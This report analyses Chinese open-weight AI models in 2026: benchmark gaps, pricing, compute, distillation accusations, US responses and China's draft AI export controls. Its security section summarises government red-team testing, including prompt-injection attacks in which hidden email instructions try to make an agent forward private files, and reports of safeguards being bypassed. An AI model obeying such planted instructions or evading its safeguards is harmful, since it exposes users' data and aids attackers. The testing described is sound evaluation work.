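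Switching to another model is harder for organisations that have trained one on their own data and tested it for sensitive work, because they would have to repeat much of that effort. They would also need a good open-weight alternative. South Korea began a programme in mid-2025 to develop competitive models at home and chose five companies to lead it. In February 2026, three South Korean models were among the most popular new releases on Hugging Face at the same time. Yet most of the country's developers still build on foreign models, so having domestic alternatives has not been enough to make them switch.

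*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* concludes that dependence in science is being "distributed rather than dissolved" as researchers move from GPT to Qwen or DeepSeek. This fits the evidence, and the shift benefits researchers. In 2023, four in five papers that used a single model family relied on one American company's models, which the company could change or withdraw. A laboratory with its own copy of Qwen can repeat an experiment years later on the same model. It may still need American hardware, since Nvidia continues to dominate the market for the chips that run these models.

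## What tests, prices and computing figures show about competition

On the broadest independent tests of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed American ones by roughly three to eight months. The Chinese models usually cost less for the same work, but the discount has shrunk for the top models. Chinese developers have kept the gap this small with a small fraction of America's computing power. Efficient designs explain part of that, and US officials say that training on American models' outputs explains much of the rest.

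### How far behind the models are

The most detailed public estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, the US standards agency. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models.

To get that number, CAISI assumes that each model has an ability θ and each test task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task.

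V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI converts this gap into months by finding when American models reached a similar level. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

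DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models that were only two months old. The two estimates differ because they use different tests. CAISI committed itself to its tests before it saw the results, and some of them are not public, so developers could not have prepared for them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers Zhipu's June flagship, shows how much the choice matters. The scores are percentages:

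| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
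| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

The first two rows show almost no gap because those tests have become too easy to separate the leading models. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as either Chinese model. Developers may have trained on material that resembles the well-known public tests, which would raise their scores on them. That cannot fully explain the difference, because the hacking puzzles are also public and the gap on them is as wide as on PortBench.

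Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old when Zhipu released its model. In cybersecurity, it matched a four-month-old model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar gap. It puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

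Another method doesn't use a combined score. It picks a threshold on a test, such as 30 percent, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass it. Readers applied this method to V4 Pro in the discussion under *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They found a lag of five months behind Google's and Anthropic's models of November 2025, and eight or nine months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. The method is easy to follow, but its author acknowledged that deciding which models count at a threshold sometimes takes judgement.

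### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to overturn these estimates in July 2026. In tests run by the ranking site Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the think tank American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

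A week after the launch, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published contrary results in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. A second test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

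Both results can be right. Arena measures which answers people prefer, and K3 makes attractive web pages. Breaking into a network requires long chains of correct decisions, where small weaknesses add up. Fedasiuk's figure of "weeks" applies only to K3's strongest areas.

K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on 23 October, came closer on broad tests. It scored 55 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from ten evaluations. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists only Claude Opus 5.5 above it, at 58, and puts Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. K3.1 Pro also passed two open rivals, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

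Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported a lower index score for the model, 46 to 47, which put it some 11 to 12 points behind the closed leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, which explains part of the wider gap. New competitors cannot lower K3.1 Pro's own score, so Artificial Analysis probably changed its tests or scale as well, though EconoTimes gives no reason for the drop. The article also cites a separate "Progress Index" on which K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American model.

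Arena's ranking of AI agents is even less favorable. It is based on signs of success or failure in real working sessions, such as users confirming that a task is finished, complaining or correcting the agent, rather than on votes. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Several of the 12 models above it may be versions from the same American company, so fewer than 12 companies may be ahead.

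By early December, NIST's publication list included an evaluation of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which came out in August, but none of K3.1 Pro. The year's evaluations also concentrated on DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, and left out Qwen, the most downloaded Chinese family. The three-month figure for the newest Chinese models, a rough one from a new index, is therefore less well supported than the six to eight months that CAISI found for models released between April and June.

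### What the tests found about security

CAISI also examined how easily attackers could turn GLM-5.2 against its user or use it to cause harm. An AI agent that reads email may open a message with hidden instructions, such as to forward private files. CAISI tried 31 published attacks of this kind, and none worked. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

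GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical exercises in attacking software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. K3 did not refuse to attempt attacks in the joint test either.

The strongest criticism concerns GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and gains if customers distrust a free rival. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 make the general claim believable, though not necessarily the exact percentages. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use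 the model too.

These comparisons do not separate the effects of nationality from those of openness. Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests, whether the model is Chinese or American, which is why CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse. A fairer test of Chinese practice would compare Chinese and American open-weight models of similar ability. Neither set of tests provides much evidence about privacy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the results do not show what happens to data customers send to Zhipu.

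### Prices for the same work

Developers charge by the token, usually with one price for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes. Some models write far more than others to finish the same job, so a model with lower listed prices can still cost more to use. CAISI and Artificial Analysis therefore also measure the cost of completing a task.

| Date | Chinese model | American model | Measure |
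|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5: $1.20 | GPT-5.2: $4.81 | Million tokens, mixed price |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 53% cheaper to 41% dearer | GPT-5.4 mini | Same tasks, seven tests |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3: $0.95 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $1.06; Fable 5: $2.75 | Average task |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: $2 read, $10 written | GPT-6.1 Sol: the same; Opus 5.5: double | Million tokens |

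The mixed price in the first row assumes three tokens read for every one written. At that ratio, V4 Pro costs about $2.18 per million tokens and GPT-5.4 mini about $1.69, but V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of CAISI's seven tests. One likely reason is that an agent repeatedly sends the same long text to the model, and DeepSeek charges only about a fifth as much as OpenAI for text the servers have recently processed.

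K3.1 Pro's mixed price is $4, more than three times that of K2.5 nine months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model wrote 150 million tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models, at an average cost of $2.11 per task. Moonshot has moved from selling cheap substitutes to charging roughly what OpenAI charges for a mid-priced model.

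Open weights push prices down because many companies can sell the same model. If a hosting company rents machines for $30 an hour and processes 15 million tokens in that time, its cost is $2 per million tokens. If the developer charges $5, the host can charge $3 and still make money, and a second host with better software might charge $2.50. Neither host paid to train the model, so competition drives the price towards the cost of running it. With a closed model, a rival has to train something comparable before it can undercut the developer.

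The pressure is weaker for the largest models. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, so few companies can host it well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the company's own licence instead of a standard permissive one, and the K3 licence already required large resellers to negotiate. DeepSeek's V4 Pro carries the MIT licence, so DeepSeek's own low prices are the only barrier to other hosts undercutting it.

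Public money lowers some prices too. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and that the government subsidises users' access to models. Luong says prices are also low because Chinese customers are less willing than Americans to pay for software.

### The compute gap

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has put Chinese compute at 5 percent of the American level. Liang has been raising money to buy chips, so he has a reason to stress the shortage, but investment figures also show a very large gap. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by Luong, estimated 2025 capital spending on AI at no less than $350 billion for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, and at less than $40 billion for China's major cloud companies, or at most about 11 percent of the American total. It expected the American companies to spend over $400 billion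 in 2026 and Chinese spending to stay level.

The Chinese figure may be too low. Luong's list of the companies behind it includes Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu but not ByteDance, which runs the country's most popular chatbot. Bank of America estimated $98 billion for China, or 28 percent of the American figure. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, so a yuan spent on a data centre buys less computing, and many of the local centres that officials built are partly idle.

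By Luong's figures, the American company xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Alibaba needed less partly because of a design called mixture of experts.

An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion for each token, so it does roughly a twenty-seventh of the arithmetic per token that a dense model of the same size would.

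The saving applies to training too. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for every token of text. A dense model with Qwen3-Max's one trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens would need about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. Luong gives the actual figure as 1.5 × 10^25, about 14 times less. The host still needs enough memory to keep every expert loaded, because the router may select any of them at any moment. A mixture-of-experts model is also usually weaker than a dense model of the same total size, though a dense model that large would be too expensive for most developers to train.

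DeepSeek's success made very large versions of the design popular, though DeepSeek did not invent it. The design helps Chinese developers do more with their chips, but the leading American companies also use it, so it gives Chinese developers no advantage over them. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot also swapped some of K3's attention layers, the parts that compare each token with earlier ones, for a kind that needs less computation.

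A chip shortage can slow releases even when a model's design is efficient. In late November EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing might delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027, and that the interval between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or longer. If that happens, the gap in months may widen again in 2027.

### The "two loops" argument

Luong, a policy analyst at the US-China Commission, argues that chip controls address only half of the competition, which consists of two feedback loops. In the digital loop, wide adoption leads to better models, which attract more users. In the physical loop, cheap open models make it easier to install AI in factories, warehouses and robots. These installations produce data that nobody can collect from the internet, and the data improve the next generation of models.

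A camera that checks a production line for faults needs a small vision model that can run on a modest chip, and a developer can make such a model by further training an open one. Luong cites researchers at Nvidia who argue that small models can handle most of an AI agent's routine subtasks at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of large ones. If most of the economic value comes from small models, controls on the most advanced chips will not restrict it.

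Download counts are good evidence that open release leads to wide adoption, and developers do build on each other's work. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small model for describing videos that ByteDance had made from one of Alibaba's. Shanghai AI Lab built a robot-control model on a small Qwen model.

It is less clear that adoption abroad improves the original developer's next model. Yang Zhilin said that releasing Kimi K2 brought Moonshot customers but did not improve its base model. When someone in Seoul adapts Qwen for legal work, Alibaba learns that people want legal models but does not receive the training documents. Chinese labs gain more from studying each other's methods, which requires published papers and weights but not millions of foreign users.

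The second loop has the weakest support. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection with high-definition cameras cut equipment repairs by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million yuan a year. This shows that industrial AI can save money, but not that the factory used an open-weight model or that its images ever reached a company that trains models for others. A manufacturer may well regard such data as a trade secret. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered" in 2025, and the country's data-security law restricts sharing. Beijing has tried to help by letting companies count data as an asset in their accounts.

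American products still led by a wide margin among consumers. RAND found that US models received 93 percent of visits to the main language-model websites in August 2025, according to Luong. That December, ChatGPT's site had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek's had 451 million. These figures don't cover factories or open models that run inside other companies' products, so they do not refute Luong. They show that a model can be a popular free download without becoming a popular service. Luong's argument would be much stronger with evidence that a robot or inspection model had improved because of data pooled from many Chinese factories.

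### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is standard and not illegal in itself, though it can breach the American companies' terms.

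In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

With distillation, a developer does not have to find good solutions by trial and error or pay experts to write examples. But the developer still needs chips to train the underlying model on trillions of tokens, and more chips to run it for users.

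The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents the joint cyber test as support for the accusation. This is plausible because Claude's safeguards block much hacking work, so a model trained on Claude's answers would pick up its coding style but few of its attack skills. K3 was strong at coding and weak at attacks, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, since CAISI placed it closer to the American frontier in cybersecurity than overall, and Zhipu's next model was stronger still.

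The lag of several months is consistent with both copying and independent research. A company that copied each new American model would trail by about the time it takes to collect the model's answers and retrain, and a company that did all its own research with far fewer chips would trail by about as long. K3.1 Pro's results in October are harder to explain by copying alone, because it scored above most of the American models it could have copied. It might still have learned from several of them and then improved through its own training.

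The evidence supports describing distillation as "one factor among several" better than it supports the official's stronger claim. Chinese labs have published efficient designs and training methods that American companies now use, and distillation cannot account for those. Training the same model with and without American outputs could measure distillation's contribution, but only the developers can run this experiment, and they have little reason to publish the result.

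### How the United States has responded

American policy targets both the companies and their products. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the company but does not stop Americans from downloading its GLM models. Early the same year, Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices, mainly because its app sends data to servers in China. Banning the app does little about businesses that run the weights in their own data centres. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI systems before agencies use them.

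Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that in August 2026 the White House was drafting plans to require governments to pick a side in AI and stay out of Beijing's framework. Such a demand could affect cloud contracts and WAICO membership, but it would be very difficult to apply to weights already on thousands of computers.

The government has also encouraged American open models. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called them important to the country's lead. That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history". Nvidia released Nemotron 3 in March 2026. It sells chips to almost everyone who runs a model, so free models help its business. Meta, once the main American supporter of open weights, was reported in late 2025 to be moving towards closed models,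 partly because Chinese labs had learned so much from Llama.

GLM-5.3 divided the industry further. Zhipu held the weights back for about two weeks while security partners tested the model, then released them under the MIT licence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that critics of open release could point to the model's abilities, while supporters could point to the testing period.

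Supporters of open weights also argue that security teams need strong models they can run themselves. Hugging Face, for example, ran a Chinese model itself to investigate a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable security models only to organisations that register, which keeps out some attackers but also small companies and foreign hospitals that cannot get approval. If the United States banned Chinese weights, criminals could still download them elsewhere. The ban would mostly affect lawful users, unless American companies offered an open model of similar quality.

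### Competition among Chinese companies

The lead among Chinese developers has changed repeatedly. In November 2025 CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek took that place in April 2026, and Zhipu was ahead in June. Moonshot passed Zhipu on the joint cyber tests in July, Zhipu followed with GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot led the open models again in October. Alibaba and Xiaomi also competed. The cumulative number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, according to counts by the research group Epoch AI, cited by Luong.

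This competition is good for users, but it makes it hard for developers to recover the cost of a model. A company may have only two or three months before a rival releases something better, and if its licence is permissive, other hosts can sell the same model in the meantime. Liang expects only three or four developers to survive because of this kind of pressure. Moonshot's higher prices and stricter licences look like an attempt to earn more from each release while it is ahead.

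Investors have so far kept the competition going. CAISI reports that Zhipu's revenue doubled every year from 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025, and that its market value was $65 billion in mid-July 2026. That is more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. But Zhipu's shares fell 3.6 percent on the day it announced GLM-5.3, even though the model had improved, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

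Consolidation would probably favour companies that can fund models from their other businesses. Alibaba has its cloud business and Xiaomi sells phones and cars, while Zhipu and Moonshot depend much more on investors. A chip shortage would hurt these specialists first if it delayed their releases, because being ahead lets them charge more. State investors and local governments could still keep weaker developers alive, as they often have in other Chinese industries, which would prolong the low prices.

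## What the 2026 export-control debate reveals

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the largest and most capable language models. Companies could still publish the weights of restricted models with a licence, which the commerce ministry promises to issue almost immediately. The government would keep supporting open release while gaining a legal way to block individual releases. The ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December.

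### From a blocked sale to a draft list

Chinese officials were worried about losing AI technology before they turned to open weights. In the summer of 2025 Manus, which had built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to the South Reviews article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, said on the Trivium China Podcast that the deal made regulators realise China now had advanced technology of its own to protect and needed legal tools to control its outflow.

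In May the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable with legal scholars. One of them, Chen Bing of Nankai University, proposed three tiers of control, which Cheung and Wang describe. The October draft has a similar structure but is more lenient towards frontier models:

| Chen's tier | Chen's proposal | Closest match in the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose technology | Filing with a regulator | Not listed, so free to export |
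| Strategic and frontier technology | Export controls and a security assessment | Restricted; automatic licence for open release |
| Core technology that affects national security | No open release, or only a limited and tightly controlled one | Prohibited |

Tiered governance had no official status in May, though scholars had recommended it for several years. One of them, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led the drafting of a model AI law, an expert proposal that the legislature did not commission.

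Reuters reported in early July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The most restrictive option was a ban on public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Later that month the Financial Times reported talks on limiting the transfer of weights and training data abroad. Regulators had also discussed stopping foreign factories from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance.

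Schaefer correctly identified one of the tools the ministry might use. The ministry runs a control list for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and requires export licences for rare earths under the same system. With the science ministry, it also manages a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. China had used that catalogue to prevent an unapproved transfer of TikTok's technology. In October the ministries proposed adding AI models to the catalogue.

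The draft was milder than the options in the July reports. It contains no general ban on publishing weights and would make licensing easier for Chinese companies that have their chips made abroad. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said officials had listened to the main companies before issuing it. Regulators also softened the 2023 rules on generative AI after companies and scholars objected. However, the July reports may have described ideas that officials never seriously favoured, so the companies may have won less than the comparison suggests.

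### What the draft would control

The notice from 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, covers 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. Xinhua reported that 14 are in the prohibited class and 26 in the restricted class. Exporters would not be able to sell or license prohibited technologies abroad, and would need a licence to export restricted ones. The public had until 15 November to comment.

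华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) describes the main AI technologies whose export would be prohibited. One entry covers models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in the country's data-security law. Another covers high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ministries would also prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code.

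The restricted class is broader. It covers models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, and models whose core technology meets any one of three thresholds: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Agents have their own thresholds, such as the ability to coordinate 60 agents at once or choose accurately among 200 outside tools. The class also includes AI that helps people find flaws in software and some designs for stacked AI chips.

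The compute threshold is likely to matter less than the other two for current open-weight models. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, Moonshot would have to train such a model on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than four times what Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. But K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and easily passes the size threshold, as do Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, does not, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten.

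A top-ten threshold is awkward because rankings disagree. In October, only one model scored above K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, but 12 ranked above it in Arena's test of agents. A smaller model with the same results could be restricted under one ranking but not the other. It could also stop being restricted once ten better models had appeared, even if its weights had not changed.

The ministries exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The published versions of K3, Qwen3.8-Max and V4-Pro would therefore be exempt even though they meet a threshold. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than two trillion parameters, but its weights are closed, so this exclusion does not apply to it.

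For everything else, the spokesperson said, the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The answer depends on how a company offers its model:

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app, website or online software | No export control |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on a user's own device | No export control |
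| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed; may be automatic |
| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence needed; automatic |

The exemption for API access suits the developers' finances. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that foreign demand had become the main source of growth for Chinese labs because customers at home pay little for text models.

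The draft may also let WAICO, the AI organisation China launched in July, offer its members more than the published Chinese models that anyone can already download. The spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. If other countries had to wait for licences to install unpublished models, members would benefit from faster treatment.

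The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Officials have indeed revised the catalogue several times since 2001. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead presents the latest revision as part of the competition with Washington. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), defends it as protection against other countries "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. His argument comes closer to explaining the new AI entries than the ministry's description does.

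### Registration before the rules are final

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete by that date, and it will apply until the revised catalogue takes effect. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add cases. Exporters have to identify themselves, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value of the deal. Officials say they want to learn what companies plan to export and to catch risks early.

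DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose models people abroad were already using, registered within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that both companies had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). The ministry's notice requires only registration and describes no approval step, although news reports described the process as clearance or approval.

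### Publishing a new restricted model

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters on public text and wants to post it on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. The model's size puts it in the restricted class. It is not in the prohibited class, because the company used no core data. The exclusion for public technology does not yet apply, because nobody outside the company has the weights.

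The company would probably have to register under the interim rules, because an MIT licence lets people everywhere use the model, which amounts to licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered for open releases. The details required for registration suit a sale to one buyer better than a free download, since the company cannot name its recipients in advance and the expected value is zero. Once it has registered, the company can post the weights.

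If the draft became final without changes, the company would need an export licence instead. Open release qualifies for an automatic licence, and the spokesperson said such exports could basically proceed as soon as the company reported them. Once published, the weights would be public technology, so a hosting company in Frankfurt could run the model without permission from China.

If the company trained an improved version and kept it private, a bank in Jakarta could use it through the API without a licence. If the bank wanted it on its own servers, the company would have to apply for a licence, with no promise of automatic approval. And if the company had trained the model on core data, it could not export the technology through any arrangement that transfers the weights, including open release.

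Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week after the ministries issued the draft, and it posted the weights in November. The model is well above the size threshold, so the interim rules did not prevent the kind of open release the draft would restrict. The reports about DeepSeek and MiniMax do not cover whether Moonshot registered.

"Automatic" licences may not be fast in practice. Schaefer warned in July, before the draft appeared, that the commerce ministry has a poor record of issuing export licences on time. Rare-earth shipments were delayed even when the buyer, the seller, the ministry and top leaders all wanted them to go ahead. Companies that needed approval to send data abroad had similar trouble with the internet regulator for two and a half years. Officials had no clear definition of safe data, and none of them wanted to be responsible for approving a security risk. Schaefer says the AI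 market changes shape every two months, so a model held up by licensing could be outdated before anyone can download it.

### The safety case for limits

Gu Lingyun, a scholar at the May roundtable, raised the concern that a company cannot recall published weights if it finds a dangerous fault in them, whereas it could withdraw a closed model the same day. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to ignore its safeguards, so its developer cannot guarantee that it will keep refusing harmful requests.

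The legal scholar Huang Li wants the government to keep a list of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. The second criterion would be hard to apply because defenders also need to find weaknesses. Hugging Face, for example, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models had refused to help.

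Schaefer also points to a diplomatic risk. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack another country, foreign governments might blame Beijing for allowing the model's release, or suspect Beijing of planning the attack. Attackers could also use the model against infrastructure in China.

The October draft does little about these dangers. Publishing weights is the one kind of export that nobody can reverse, yet it qualifies for an automatic licence, while installing the same model for one known customer without publishing it may not. This makes sense if the main aim is to keep valuable secrets from foreign companies, as in the Manus case, but much less sense if it is to prevent misuse. The thresholds are also based on size and rank instead of danger, although the entries on malicious code and software flaws address specific threats.

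A safety-based system would need someone to test models before release. Schaefer points out that the commerce ministry has no testing expertise and would have to rely on another body. Shanghai AI Lab is an obvious candidate because it trains large models and runs the testing platform OpenCompass. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, sees it becoming China's closest equivalent to an engineering-focused testing laboratory. But Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can legally demand access to companies' unreleased models, or that its results affect approvals. The lab also develops models that compete with those it might test. A formal testing role would give this state-backed regional lab much more influence over open releases than its own models have had.

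### The Chinese case against limits

Supporters of openness argue that it also serves national security. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, two legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang, say that when a bank or ministry relies on a foreign closed model, its data leave the country, nobody in China can inspect the system, and the supplier can cut off service. A closed Chinese model solves the first two problems but not the third. An organisation that holds the weights can run the model offline and train it further on classified data.

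This is a good argument for giving the weights to Chinese institutions, but not necessarily to everyone. Moonshot could supply them to a ministry under a private contract. Open release is cheaper and saves each institution from negotiating, which helped dozens of local governments install DeepSeek in early 2025. A ban on foreign downloads would preserve most of this benefit if Chinese users could still get the files at home.

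The argument about chips has a similar weakness. When weights are public, every Chinese chipmaker can adjust its products to run the model well. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that Chinese chips were quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from its CUDA software, though it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could share its weights with Huawei alone, but that might leave out smaller chipmakers and would prevent foreign developers from contributing improvements.

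Influence abroad is the strongest of these arguments because it depends on foreign users having the weights. Schaefer says many companies want cheap AI they can control, and that few competitive American models meet this demand. She thinks a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the most momentum Chinese technology has ever had. She expects the demand to last longest in developing countries, where start-ups and public bodies have less money.

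Some in the industry also doubt that publishing the largest models adds much danger. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to use them at a scale that would threaten China. The United States has enough, but it already has better models. The engineer's company benefits from open release, and the argument holds only if smaller models are not dangerous. Criminals can rent computing power, and a smaller model might one day match the largest ones at hacking.

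### What lab leaders said

Alvin Wang Graylin, who co-wrote the Asia Society report, met leaders of Chinese labs around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. They said they felt no government pressure to close their models and called Alibaba's decision to withhold some weights a business matter. Chinese media reports from January support their view of Alibaba. Its engineers reportedly wanted full release while managers cared more about revenue from API sales, a disagreement that may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer.

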